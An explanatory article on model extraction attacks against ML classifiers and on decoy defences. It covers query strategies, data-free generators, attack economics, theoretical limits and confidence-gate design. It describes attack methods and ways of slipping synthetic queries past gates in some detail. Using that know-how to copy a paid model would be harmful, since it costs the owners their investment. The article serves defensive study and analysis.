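# Decoys against model copying: hiding a model's real decision boundaries or misleading the attacker

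## Copying a model by querying it, and what a decoy changes

Model extraction is the copying of a machine learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its answers. Many companies sell this kind of access. A customer submits a photograph or a row of figures over the internet and pays a small fee for a prediction, while the model stays on the company's servers. An attacker can save the inputs and predictions and train a second model on them. If the second model performs about as well as the first, the attacker has a working product without having assembled the original training data or paid experts to label it. Papers call the first model the victim or target and the second a clone, surrogate or substitute. Plainer names are the real model and the copy.

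Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, list rate limits, monitoring for suspicious query patterns, and changing or truncating the answers as defenses against copying. Decoys are one way to change the answers. For some queries, a separate component called the decoy module replies in place of the real model, with plausible-looking predictions of its own.

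### A model with one line in it

A simple classifier is enough to show how copying works. The one in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) takes two numbers, x and y, and assigns points above the line y = αx to class A and points below it to class B. The line is the model's decision boundary, the surface in input space where the answer changes from one class to another. The owner knows that α = 1, and the attacker wants to learn this value.

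Suppose first that the service returns only the top class, called a hard label. The attacker holds x at 50, tries y = 60 and gets A, then tries y = 40 and gets B, so the boundary crosses the line x = 50 between those two points. Each further query can halve the gap, and ten of them locate the crossing to within 0.02.

Soft labels, which give a probability for every class, let the attacker copy the model with far fewer queries. Suppose the log-odds of class A are w(y − αx), where w sets how sharply the probability changes near the line. The attacker sends (50, 60) and (40, 60) and gets probabilities of 0.731 and 0.881 for class A. These correspond to log-odds of 1 and 2, so 60w − 50wα = 1 and 60w − 40wα = 2. Solving these equations gives w = 0.1 and α = 1, so the attacker has an exact copy of the model after two queries.

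According to Zhao and colleagues, this equation-solving takes one to four queries per parameter for linear models in general. It rarely works on deep neural networks, because the equations become too hard to set up and solve, so the attacker trains a copy in the ordinary way instead. The saved inputs serve as training examples, the real model's answers serve as labels, and an optimiser adjusts the copy until its answers match. The attacker does not need to know the real model's architecture, because any network of reasonable size that suits the type of input will usually work. Success is commonly measured by the copy's accuracy on the real model's task, often given as a fraction of the real model's accuracy.

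### Where the queries come from

The attacker still needs inputs to send. The ideal inputs are in-distribution, meaning they resemble the data the owner trained the real model to handle, such as bird photographs for a bird classifier or retinal scans for a model that grades eye disease. All other inputs are out-of-distribution. The in-distribution data an attacker already has is called the attacker's prior knowledge, and papers usually report it as a percentage of the real model's training set. Because this data is often scarce or private, researchers have developed attacks that need little or none of it.

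The earliest grows its queries from a handful of seeds. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned hard labels only. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the real model label them, and trained a first copy that got 18.7% of test digits right. They then enlarged the set by what they named Jacobian-based augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that records how each output of a network responds to each input value. The attacker cannot compute it for the real model but can for the copy, and uses it to shift every pixel of an image by a fixed step λ:

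new x = x + λ · sign(derivative of the copy's score for the real model's label)

The real model labels the new images, the training set doubles, and the copy trains again from scratch. After six rounds, the set had grown from 100 digits to 6,400 inputs and the copy's accuracy was 67.0%. A second run, which started from 150 images in a standard test set, reached 81.2%. The real model's accuracy was 94.97%. The team had first tried random noise, but the copies learned nothing from it. Papernot and colleagues cared less about accuracy than about the boundaries, which they needed to craft inputs that would fool the real model. Later work considers the method a poor way to get a usable product. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes its success as limited to small datasets, and *D-ADD* (2025) puts the accuracy of such copies far below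 what other attacks achieve.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) used a simpler attack that turned out to be stronger, which was to send real photographs of almost anything. The four real models recognised 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease. The team sent each model 60,000 random pictures from ImageNet or OpenImages, two large public collections of everyday photographs, and trained a copy on the soft labels. The copies reached 81% to 96% of the real models' accuracy. Only about 1% of the bird species have a matching category in ImageNet, yet the bird copy scored 68.0% against the real model's 76.5%. None of the eye-disease grades have a match, and that copy still scored 47.7% against 58.1%. Both the real models and the copies started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which probably explains some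 of this, because the copies had good general-purpose visual features before the first query. Still, the attack also worked on a commercial service that reports facial characteristics. Using pictures of faces and $30 in fees, the team made copies with 76% to 82% of the service's performance.

Orekondy and colleagues also tested a policy that learns from the model's answers which categories of pictures are worth sending. When the pool of pictures included the real training data, the policy needed 10,000 queries to match what random choice had achieved on the bird task with 60,000. With an unrelated pool, the gain was mostly marginal. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses their method, Knockoff Nets, with the adaptive policy, as one of its two extraction procedures.

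Data-free extraction dispenses with real inputs altogether. In the version of Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, a generator network turns random noise z into images, which go both to the real model V and to the copy S. The optimiser trains the copy to reduce the disagreement between the two and the generator G to increase it:

min over S, max over G, of the average of L(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))

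Here L adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The attacker has to reconstruct the real model's logits from its soft labels. Training the generator also requires derivatives of the real model, which nobody outside the company can compute directly, so the attacker estimates them by sending slightly altered versions of each image and comparing the answers. This is one reason the method needs so many queries. Truong and colleagues used 2 million to reach 99% of the real model's accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 20 million to reach 92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The generated images don't have to look like photographs, as long as the copy's output on them still differs from the real model's.

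### Why answers about unrelated inputs are worth having

Even a picture of a bus can help an attacker copy a bird classifier. The one-line model helps explain why. Shafran and colleagues mark the stretch from x = 20 to x = 80 as in-distribution and the rest as out-of-distribution. An attacker who sends only points with x below 20 recovers α just as well as one who samples the middle, because the same line runs through both. A neural network is similar in that a single set of parameters produces all of its answers. The layers that detect edges, textures and shapes in birds also process the bus, and the soft label imperfectly reflects which of those features the bus activated. Tens of thousands of these labels can together constrain the copy fairly tightly.

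How accurate the copy is depends on the inputs and on the task. Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 model with 95.5% accuracy using three different sets of pictures. With CIFAR-100, whose photographs come from the same parent collection, the copy reached 93.5%. With house numbers it reached at most 66.6%, and with handwritten digits 37.2%. A model trained on house numbers was much easier to copy, and even queries of completely random values produced a copy with over 84% accuracy. Truong and colleagues suspect that reading digits is an easier task, so even meaningless inputs exercise most of what the network has learned. Together with the Knockoff Nets results, the experiment suggests that some unrelated pictures work better than others. ImageNet contains few of the right birds, but it is a large, varied set of natural photographs, whereas a set of handwritten digits has none of these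 advantages.

A decoy is meant to cut off this flow of information. In the one-line model, customers' queries all fall between 20 and 80, and correct answers outside that range are useful to the attacker only as evidence about the boundary inside it. The owner can therefore bend the boundary outside that range without changing the service for customers.

### The hybrid and its two goals

Shafran and colleagues did this to neural networks. Their hybrid combines the real model, a decoy module with its own decision boundaries, and a gate, the rule that decides which of the two answers a query. Their gate decides based on how confident the real model is. From outside, the hybrid looks like a single classifier.

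In a paper revised in 2024, Shafran and colleagues used the hybrid to measure how much of the success of published attacks comes from clever querying and how much from prior knowledge. The two are hard to separate while answers to out-of-distribution queries keep revealing information about the real model. The decoy reduces that information, and the drop in the copy's accuracy indicates how much the attacker had been gaining from it. Shafran and colleagues state expressly that they do not present the hybrid as a defence. This matters to anyone who uses their numbers to argue for a product, because a crude gate and a cooperative attacker can be enough for a measurement, but a defence also has to handle customers with unusual inputs and attackers who suspect a decoy.

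An appendix to the paper gives the design two goals. The first is to avoid leakage, so that the decoy's answers reveal nothing about how the real model behaves in-distribution. The second is to waste the attacker's queries and the copy's capacity on boundaries that exist only in the decoy. In the one-line model, the first goal requires the outer segments to have slopes unrelated to α. The second requires more segments, since an attacker who cannot tell where the in-distribution stretch begins and ends has to fit them all.

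A decoy can meet one goal and miss the other. If it returned the same class for every query, it would leak almost nothing about the real model's boundaries, but a copy would learn it after a few examples. A decoy made by lightly distorting the real model could have very intricate boundaries, but every query used to learn them would also reveal something true about the real model.

J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who studied trickery in war, espionage and stage magic, divided deception into hiding the real and showing the false. For a decoy against model copying, hiding means not leaking the model's real boundaries, and showing means presenting fake ones. Work in computer security has mostly concerned showing. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a paper on planting false answers in language models, traces the practice from the invented "SDInet" documents that Clifford Stoll left for an intruder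 to find, through honeypots (machines set up to be attacked) and decoy documents, to honeywords, which are false passwords stored beside the true one. The paper takes two requirements from this tradition that also apply to model extraction: the attacker must not be able to tell false from real with the number of observations available, and the deception must remain useful once people know about it. Hiding needs separate attention here because, while a honeypot can be an empty machine, a decoy module answers through the same interface as the model it protects, and if its builder made it from that model, its answers may reveal the original.

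### Restricting the service openly

An owner who dislikes trickery can openly restrict what the service returns. The mildest restriction is to round the probabilities. In the one-line example, rounding 0.731 and 0.881 to 0.7 and 0.9 gives the attacker a slope of 1.07 instead of 1, which is no longer exact but still a decent approximation. In published results, rounding likewise does more harm to attacks that rely on exact values than to attacks that train a copy. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes an attack on decision trees that uses exact confidence values to tell a tree's branches apart, and for some trees rounding to three or four decimal places badly weakened it. When Orekondy and colleagues rounded the answers of their 256-class object model to two decimals, a trained copy kept 99% of the accuracy it had reached with full answers. It kept 96% when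 the model returned only the top five probabilities, and 91% with the top two.

Returning only hard labels had a larger effect, reducing the copy's accuracy to between 0.76 and 0.84 of its former level. That is a real loss for the attacker, though hardly a prohibitive one, and the restriction also affects every customer who needs to know how confident the model is. Papernot's attack used only hard labels, so the restriction would not weaken it.

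If the owner can recognise suspicious queries, refusing them spares ordinary customers. A refusal reveals no class or probability, but it shows the attacker that the input was no use. The attacker can then drop it from the training set and try something closer to the real task. A decoy avoids giving this hint because it looks like a normal answer, and an attacker who trusts it pays for the query and then trains on the result.

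The decoy also misleads honest customers when the gate produces a false positive, meaning that it sends an in-distribution query to the decoy. A customer who submits an unusual but legitimate retinal scan then gets a confident grade that has no connection to the scan, and can't tell this from the answer. If the system refused the query instead, the customer would get an error message and could ask a doctor.

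## Deciding which attackers a decoy can hurt

A decoy is worth its false positives only if it hurts likely attackers. Some attackers would never notice it, because the gate should pass all their queries to the real model. Shafran and colleagues start by asking what attackers hope to save by copying, which determines which of them a decoy would miss.

### What copying saves

Someone who trains a classifier from scratch has to obtain each example and then pay a person to label it:

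cost = number of points × (label price + collection price)

The attacker's cost has the same form. The query fee replaces the label price, and the collection price is the cost of obtaining an input worth sending. Copying makes sense when the attacker's cost is the lower of the two for a model of similar quality.

Suppose a retinal scan costs $20 to obtain and a specialist charges $5 to grade it, so that 10,000 graded scans cost $250,000. A chain of clinics that already has 10,000 scans needs only the grading, so copying someone else's model can save it at most $50,000. An attacker who can train a copy on the model's answers about holiday photographs also saves the $200,000 for scans. A decoy can remove the saving on scans by making those answers worthless, but it cannot remove the saving on grading.

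Shafran and colleagues work out the figures for CIFAR-10, counting only the labels, which they value at $2,400. An attack with 20 million queries, the number that Truong and colleagues needed for data-free extraction, breaks even at $2,400 / 20,000,000, or $0.00012 a query. An attack that needs only 3,000 points, about 5% of the data, breaks even at $0.80. (They name Google Cloud as the labelling service, but the $2,400 is Amazon's price. Google's is $2,000, which lowers the two results to $0.0001 and about $0.67.)

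Actual query prices have been close to the lower figure. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) lists $0.0001 per online prediction from Amazon and $0.0005 from Microsoft. At those prices, 20 million queries would have cost $2,000 from Amazon, which is barely worthwhile, and $10,000 from Microsoft, which is far too expensive. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, later copied a CIFAR-10 model with about 8 million queries using only hard labels, where an earlier hard-label method had needed 4 billion. That raises the break-even price to $0.0003 per query.

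These margins determine how much the owner gains from wasting an attacker's effort. If a decoy doubles the number of queries an attack needs, it halves the break-even price per query. The 20-million-query attack at Amazon's price would then cost $4,000, more than the $2,400 it saves. An attack that costs a tenth of what it saves would still save money after the same doubling.

The $0.80 figure makes the attack look too worthwhile, because it compares the cost of labelling the whole collection with an attack that uses only a twentieth of it. Human labels cost four or five cents an image if the whole set costs $2,400. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photographs could have them labelled for less than $150, and would pay the service $2,400 only if its answers were far better than human labels.

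### What the attacker already has

Shafran and colleagues measured how accurate a copy an attacker could make with in-distribution data alone, by training copies on different shares of the CIFAR-10 training set. With 10% of it, or 5,000 photographs, the copy classified 79.21% of test images correctly. With 50% it reached 92.09%, and the real model, trained on everything, scored 95.54%. Those 25,000 photographs produced a more accurate copy than the 20 million generated images that Truong and colleagues used, which yielded about 88%. The attacker's prior knowledge also mattered more than the method of choosing queries in experiments on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

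They then labelled the same inputs with either the real model's answers or the true labels, and the true labels worked about as well. An attacker who holds unlabelled in-distribution data therefore gains little from the real model beyond a cheap replacement for human annotators.

This result casts doubt on reports, mentioned by Shafran and colleagues, that a small neural network was copied with around a thousand queries and a language classifier with around two thousand. Researchers in active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn from as few labels as possible, face nearly the same problem as the attacker. An attack that could learn a task from so few answers would also be a breakthrough in active learning, yet researchers in that field report much more modest savings. Shafran and colleagues favour the explanation that the attackers in these studies began with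 data from the right distribution. They recommend testing attacks with between 0% and 5% prior knowledge, and anyone evaluating a decoy should look for results in the same range.

The two kinds of saving are easy to confuse in a newer example. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) copied a hate-speech detector whose owner had trained it on 159,566 labelled sentences. They assumed that a human label and a query each cost one cent. The training labels therefore cost over $1,000, while $10 of queries produced a copy with 90% of the detector's performance. When the queries came from a different collection of hateful and offensive posts, the cost rose to about $50. But $10 would also have bought 1,000 human labels. If the labelling-oracle result carries over to this task, most of the saving came from accepting a slightly worse model and from the copy's pretrained language component, and the attacker could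 have made that saving without querying the service. The detector's answers may still have been worth somewhat more than human labels, because soft labels carry more information than a person's yes or no.

A decoy therefore affects only attackers who depend on answers to out-of-distribution queries. If an attacker has enough in-distribution inputs, or synthetic queries realistic enough to get past the gate, the real model answers them and the decoy is not used. Wang and colleagues saw this when they tested Adaptive Misinformation, a decoy defence that Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2020. It answers low-confidence queries from a second model trained to be inaccurate. The defence had little effect on the hate-speech attack, especially when the queries came from the real model's own training distribution or when there were many of them.

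### When customers and attackers send the same queries

An owner might try to mislead an attacker who has plenty of data by distorting answers to in-distribution queries too. Game-theoretic work, which models the owner and the attacker as each choosing the best reply to the other, indicates what the owner would give up by doing this.

Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, plot each pairing of attack and defence as a point with two coordinates, the accuracy that customers still get and the accuracy of the copy, both measured against the real model's undistorted answers. They then analyse a defence that answers every query in a chosen region of input space by tossing a fair coin. If 10% of queries fall in the region, customers get wrong answers to 5% of their queries on average. The attacker can't tell the real model from one that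 gives the opposite answer everywhere in the region, and has to guess between them. The copy is wrong on 10% of queries if the guess is wrong and on none if it is right, so its average error rate is 5%, the same as the customers'.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar result for linear classifiers that return hard labels. If the owner flips each label at random with a fixed probability below one half, the copy's error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries, just as it does with no defence. If the owner shifts the whole boundary by a constant, the copy learns the shifted boundary, and its error stays close to the error customers get. Like the coin-toss result, this assumes that customers and attackers draw their queries from the same distribution.

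An owner who knows something about the attacker, such as how they will train the copy, can do better than this even exchange. Wang and colleagues designed a defence called Order Disguise for an attacker who fits polynomials and chooses the degree with a standard statistical criterion. It adds errors that lead the criterion to select too high a degree, which makes the attacker's curve badly wrong between the data points. In a simulation with a quadratic real model, it was the only one of five defences that harmed the copy more than the service. Few owners can expect to know the attacker's algorithm this precisely.

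A more realistic advantage is knowing that the attacker's queries fall in different places from the customers'. Xian and colleagues tested a defence that passes the model's score through a sine wave, using a flat boundary in three dimensions. When the queries were spread evenly on both sides of the boundary, customers kept 86% accuracy and the copy reached 92%, so the defence hurt customers more than the attacker. With queries mostly on one side and a gentler wave, customers kept 98% and the copy reached 90%. A decoy relies on the same advantage more directly. It harms customers only through false positives, but it may spoil nearly every answer to an attacker who sends unrelated inputs. The advantage shrinks as the two sets of queries overlap more.

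*Let Them Steal* (2026), a study of language models, considers an owner who cannot block or slow down queries at all. It treats extraction as a game in which the attacker has a fixed query budget and the owner tries to control which part of the model's knowledge each query uncovers. Because the budget is fixed, each wasted query leaves the attacker with fewer useful ones. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the defence, which an owner should be slow to assume.

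### What the impossibility results prove

Several theoretical results that seem to rule out any defence against copying depend on conditions that a decoy may or may not meet.

The most general limit, which Shafran and colleagues accept, is that an attacker with unlimited queries will defeat the hybrid. Such an attacker could in principle record the service's answer to every possible input. They would not need to know which answers came from the decoy, because the record would match the real model wherever the service does, and the service has to match it on customers' inputs. In practice nobody can do this, because the number of possible CIFAR-10 images has about 7,400 digits. The argument rules out absolute security but leaves open how much harder a decoy can make a realistic attack.

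Sanyal and colleagues credit Chandrasekaran's team with showing that "model extraction is inevitable" even when the service randomises its answers. The theorem itself is narrower. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider a two-class model and a defence that sometimes returns the wrong class. Let ρ be the highest probability of a wrong answer on any input. If ρ is below one half, the attacker can send each input many times and take the majority answer as the true one. An attack that needs q queries against the undefended model then needs

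8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

queries, where δ is the undefended attack's chance of failure and 2δ the new one. The extra cost grows only with the logarithm of q. Cleverer algorithms do better than plain repetition. In one experiment the team needed 900 queries, worth $0.09, to copy a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and 36,546 queries, worth $3.65, when the service gave the wrong answer 40% of the time.

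This theorem does not apply to a decoy with fixed answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that their proof fails for a defence that is wrong at least half the time on some inputs, and a fixed decoy is wrong every time on inputs where it disagrees with the real model. Repeating those queries only returns the same wrong answer. A decoy should not answer at random, or mix its own answers with a majority of the real model's, because an attacker could then recover the real model's answers by repeating queries.

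The theorem does hold for the rest of the service. On in-distribution inputs the hybrid is nearly always right, as it has to be if customers are to pay for it, and there the attacker doesn't even need to repeat queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also quote a standard bound for learning from examples drawn at random from the true distribution. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the attacker needs about

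(ν + ε) × d / ε²

of them, where ν is the real model's own error rate, ε is the additional error the attacker will accept, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class of models can produce. With ν at 5% and ε at 1%, that comes to 600 × d examples. For deep networks d is so large that the number is useless as a forecast, but it is finite, which is the sense in which a useful model can always be copied. The argument needs an attacker who can draw in-distribution inputs, and the experiments on prior knowledge had already put that attacker beyond a decoy's reach.

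A test in the same paper shows that a defence can stop one kind of attack and still fail against a simpler one. The defence used a fresh linear classifier, drawn from a distribution of good ones, for every answer. The best attacks that synthesise their own queries failed to recover the model, but an ordinary learner that picked its queries in advance and averaged over the answers succeeded.

Karchmer (2022), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studied defences that try to recognise copying from the distribution of a client's queries. Assuming that a well-known cryptographic problem is hard, Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this type can both leave honest clients alone and stop every attacker from copying models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute. The proof constructs attacks whose queries look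 like ordinary use. A gate that examines queries has the same weakness in principle, but the theorem covers a worst case, and the attacks people actually run may still be easy to recognise. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) addresses the related problem of attackers who search for inputs that fool a model, and derives upper limits on how many attacks a defence that remembers past queries can detect at a given false positive rate.

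Shafran and colleagues base their own doubts about the gate on a proof from work on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a detector, meaning a classifier that may also reject an input. Suppose that for a clean image it gives the right label, and that for every alteration up to a distance r it either gives the right label or rejects. One can turn it into a classifier that never rejects and withstands alterations up to r/2:

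1. Run the detector on the altered image, and if it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within r/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image is within r/2. Any image it finds is at most r/2 + r/2 = r from the clean one, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The search would take impossibly long for a real network, but it needs no additional training data, which seems to be what limits robust classifiers. A good detector would therefore amount to a breakthrough in robust classification. When Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector for CIFAR-10 implied 75% accuracy under alterations for which the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the inventors had tested their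 detectors only against fixed attacks.

The proof suggests that an attacker willing to adjust inputs can probably get some of them past a gate. But the theorem covers only images close to a clean in-distribution image, which have a correct label for the detector to give. A picture of a bus sent to a bird classifier is far from any bird image and has no correct label, so the proof doesn't settle whether a gate can reliably detect buses, including buses altered so that the real model classifies them as birds. The 12 detectors offer a better lesson for gates, because their success against fixed attacks was little guide to how well they would work against an attacker who adapts.

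### Matching the defence to the attacker

Where a decoy can't help, another option under the cost model is to make each query take more effort. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a way to do this without altering any answers. The user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it can read a prediction, and the puzzles become harder as the account's queries reveal more information, which is estimated using a measure from privacy research. Most customers would notice little, while a heavy user would spend much more computing time. The method depends on the estimate distinguishing attackers from customers, which is harder when an attacker's queries resemble a customer's or come from many accounts.

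An owner can also charge more. An attacker who uses the service to label data has no financial reason to do so once each label costs as much as one from a human. If customers won't pay that much, the owner has no purely economic defence against this attacker.

| Attacker | Does hiding help? | Does wasted effort help? | What to do instead, or as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no in-distribution data and sends millions of synthetic inputs | Yes, if the gate catches them | Yes, most of all when the attack is close to breaking even | Charge more than the break-even price |
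| Sends unrelated real photographs | Yes, if the gate catches them | Yes, though these attacks are cheap to begin with | Return less detailed answers |
| Holds a few percent of the training data and adds other inputs | Only for the added inputs | Only for the added inputs | Raise the cost per query as estimated leakage grows |
| Holds plenty of unlabelled in-distribution data, or can imitate it | No | No | Price queries near the cost of a human label, or limit them per account |
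| Holds in-distribution data and can pay annotators | No | No | Nothing in the service will help, since the attacker doesn't need it |
| Has a practically unlimited query budget | Only as a delay | Only as a delay | Cap the total number of queries |

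## Choosing which queries get the decoy

A decoy misleads everyone whose queries reach it, customers as well as attackers, so the gate that chooses which queries get the decoy matters a lot. Most published gates use the real model's confidence in its top class, which the model computes anyway.

### Confidence and a threshold

A classifier turns its logits, written z, into probabilities with the softmax function:

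p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum over all classes j of exp(z_j))

The gate compares the largest of these probabilities, p_max, with a threshold τ. If p_max is above τ, the user gets the real model's answer, and otherwise the decoy's. The rule works to the extent that a network's predictions are more confident on inputs that resemble its training data. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, checked this on a CIFAR-10 model. Unseen test images mostly got a high p_max, while photographs from CIFAR-100 and images made by Jacobian-based augmentation tended to get lower values. The groups overlap, though. In a test reported in *D-ADD*, a threshold that let through 95% of honest CIFAR-10 queries also let through 34% of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

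A higher threshold τ sends more queries of every kind to the decoy. Kariyappa and Qureshi write in their discussion of the trade-off that lowering τ catches more out-of-distribution inputs, but it catches fewer under their own equation, where an input counts as in-distribution when p_max exceeds τ. A query with a p_max of 0.7 passes at a threshold of 0.5 and goes to the decoy at 0.9. Anyone who follows the discussion and lowers τ to make the gate stricter will therefore send fewer queries to the decoy.

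Their defence also blends the two answers near the threshold:

answer = (1 − α) × real model's answer + α × decoy's answer

α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν × (p_max − τ)))

Here ν sets how abruptly the answer changes from one source to the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi use ν = 1000. With τ at 0.9, a query with a p_max of 0.905 gets an answer that is 99.3% the real model's, and a query at 0.895 gets one that is 99.3% the decoy's. The blend matters only in a band about one percentage point wide. A builder loses little by simply switching between the two models at τ, which also avoids giving out the real model's answers mixed with the decoy's.

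### Temperature

Neural networks are often very confident about nonsense. Shafran and colleagues sent random images to their CIFAR-10 model and found that 59% of them got a confidence above 90%. A gate with that threshold would have treated most of this noise as in-distribution. Their remedy was to divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T))

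At T = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and a higher T pulls the probabilities closer together. Suppose a ten-class model gives one class a logit 10 above the other nine, which are tied. Its confidence is 99.96% at temperature 1 and 94.3% at temperature 2. If the lead is only 6, the confidence is 97.8% at temperature 1 but 69.1% at temperature 2. Both inputs pass a 90% threshold at temperature 1, but only the first passes at temperature 2.

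With T = 2, the share of random images above 90% fell from 59% to 0.00001%. For the model trained on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, the share of random queries that passed fell from 45% to 0.01%. The owner can use the higher temperature only inside the gate, so customers still see the ordinary probabilities.

Much of this improvement comes from a stricter threshold. In the example with nine tied classes, 90% at temperature 2 requires the same lead as 99.86% at temperature 1. The two settings differ somewhat when the other classes are not tied, because a higher temperature gives more weight to the less likely classes. A fair comparison of temperatures uses thresholds that harm honest users equally, since at the same nominal threshold the higher temperature will always look better at catching strange inputs.

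### Training the real model on outliers

An owner who can retrain the real model can teach it to be unsure about strange inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi use a method called outlier exposure, which adds a second term to the training loss:

average of L(f(x), y) over the training data + λ × average of L(f(x′), uniform) over the outliers

The first term rewards correct labels as usual. The second, weighted by λ, rewards the model for giving every class the same probability on a set of outliers. A ten-class model that learned this perfectly would give each outlier a p_max of 10%, well below any sensible threshold.

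The outliers have to stand in for queries the owner has not yet seen. For CIFAR-10, the outliers were ImageNet photographs, and the simulated attacker sent CIFAR-100 photographs. For a model of 17 flower species, the outliers were indoor scenes, and the attacker used ImageNet. One setting of the flower defence lowered customers' accuracy from 98.2% to about 91% and held the copy to 14.3%. A rival defence that distorts every answer left the copy at 63.6% for the same loss of customer accuracy.

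The same defence did less well in later tests against generated images. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it against data-free extraction on CIFAR-10. The copy's accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 82.0%, while customers lost 0.9 points of accuracy. Using photographs as outliers may not prepare a model for a generator that keeps adapting its images to the model's answers.

### What honest users lose

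Shafran and colleagues measured how many test images their gate diverted and how accurate the whole hybrid remained. The last column in the table below uses their CIFAR-10 figures to divide the loss in accuracy by the share of queries diverted. The result is the minimum share of diverted queries that the real model would have answered correctly.

| Temperature | Threshold | CIFAR-10: honest queries diverted | CIFAR-10: accuracy | MNLI: honest queries diverted | MNLI: accuracy | CIFAR-10: diverted queries that the real model had right, at least |
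|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | no gate | 0% | 95.5% | 0% | 83.6% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 2.5% | 94.5% | 3.5% | 83.2% | 40% |
| 1 | 90% | 4.7% | 93.2% | 7.1% | 82.4% | 49% |
| 1 | 95% | 6.5% | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.5% | 54% |
| 1 | 99% | 10.6% | 88.9% | 27.7% | 75.2% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% | 9.1% | 81.9% | 55% |
| 2 | 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 32.8% | 72.8% | 72% |
| 2 | 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% | 71.1% | 49.6% | 87% |
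| 2 | 99% | 99.7% | 2.3% | 100% | 32.1% | 93% |

At temperature 1 and a threshold of 95%, the gate diverts 6.5% of honest queries and accuracy falls by 3.5 points, so the real model would have answered at least 54% of the diverted queries correctly. At temperature 2 and a threshold of 90%, the setting that stopped nearly all random images, the gate diverts 15.9% of honest queries and accuracy falls by 11.4 points, which raises that minimum to 72%. A stricter gate therefore diverts more queries that the real model handles well.

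The bottom row shows how often the decoy is right by luck. On CIFAR-10 it answers almost everything and gets about 2% right, so the last column is close to the true share. On MNLI, which has three classes, it gets 32.1% right, which is about chance, so the accuracy figures understate the harm the gate does. At temperature 1 and 95%, MNLI accuracy falls by only 2.1 points, but if the decoy was right on a third of the diverted queries, the real model must have been right on about half of them.

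The gate withholds correct answers mostly from people with unusual but legitimate inputs, which the model classifies correctly but with low confidence. Examples are a photograph taken in poor light, a rare breed of dog or a scan from an old machine. These inputs tend to come from the same customers, so an average of 6.5% could mean that most customers hardly notice the gate while one clinic with an old scanner gets decoy answers for half its patients. The table can't show this because its test images come from the same collection as the training data. An owner should measure the rate separately for each kind of customer, preferably on real traffic.

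### Strange inputs that look ordinary

The confidence gate is weakest on text. Shafran and colleagues sent their MNLI model three kinds of unrelated text: Wikipedia sentences, random sequences of real words, and random sequences of letters. The model was often highly confident about the first two, so at the lower thresholds the gate diverted few of those queries and the decoy did less to hinder copying. Only the random letters behaved like unrelated images. They attribute this to vocabulary size. A nonsense sentence made of real words shares many of them with genuine text, whereas a random image shares almost nothing with a photograph.

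Image generators may give attackers a similar advantage with pictures. Data-free extraction usually starts with an untrained generator, whose first thousands of images are noise that a gate can easily catch. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) instead starts with Stable Diffusion, a public model that already produces realistic images. The attack searches the generator's internal space for images that leave the real model uncertain between classes, then queries small variations of each. After 2,000 queries to a house-number classifier, the copy agreed with the real model on 52.1% of test images, against 35.6% for ordinary data-free extraction. By 100,000 queries, the ordinary method was slightly ahead, with 94.1% against 92.4%.

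Those percentages call for caution because they are for a service that returns only hard labels, while the search needs probabilities to measure how undecided the model is. Thesia and Suthar's claim that the attack makes traditional out-of-distribution defences obsolete also calls for caution, because they tested only two existing defences, a nearest-neighbour filter and PRADA, which looks for odd patterns in the distances between one account's queries. A confidence gate might do better against this attack, because an image that leaves the model undecided gets a low p_max. An attacker who knew about the gate could search for confident answers instead, but would learn less about the boundaries from each query.

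The defence proposed with the attack makes two checks. The first compares the real model's answer with those of several small models, each trained on part of the data, and flags the query if too few agree. The second tracks how an account's queries move through the real model's feature space, the internal representation just before its final layer. It takes the step from each query to the next and averages the cosine similarity of successive steps, which is positive when they point the same way. A search that moves steadily towards a boundary should score above zero. Honest queries that are independent of each other would score near −0.5, because a step out to an unusual input is usually followed by a step back. Thesia and Suthar expect honest traffic to score about zero, so the gap between the two kinds of traffic is wider than they assume.

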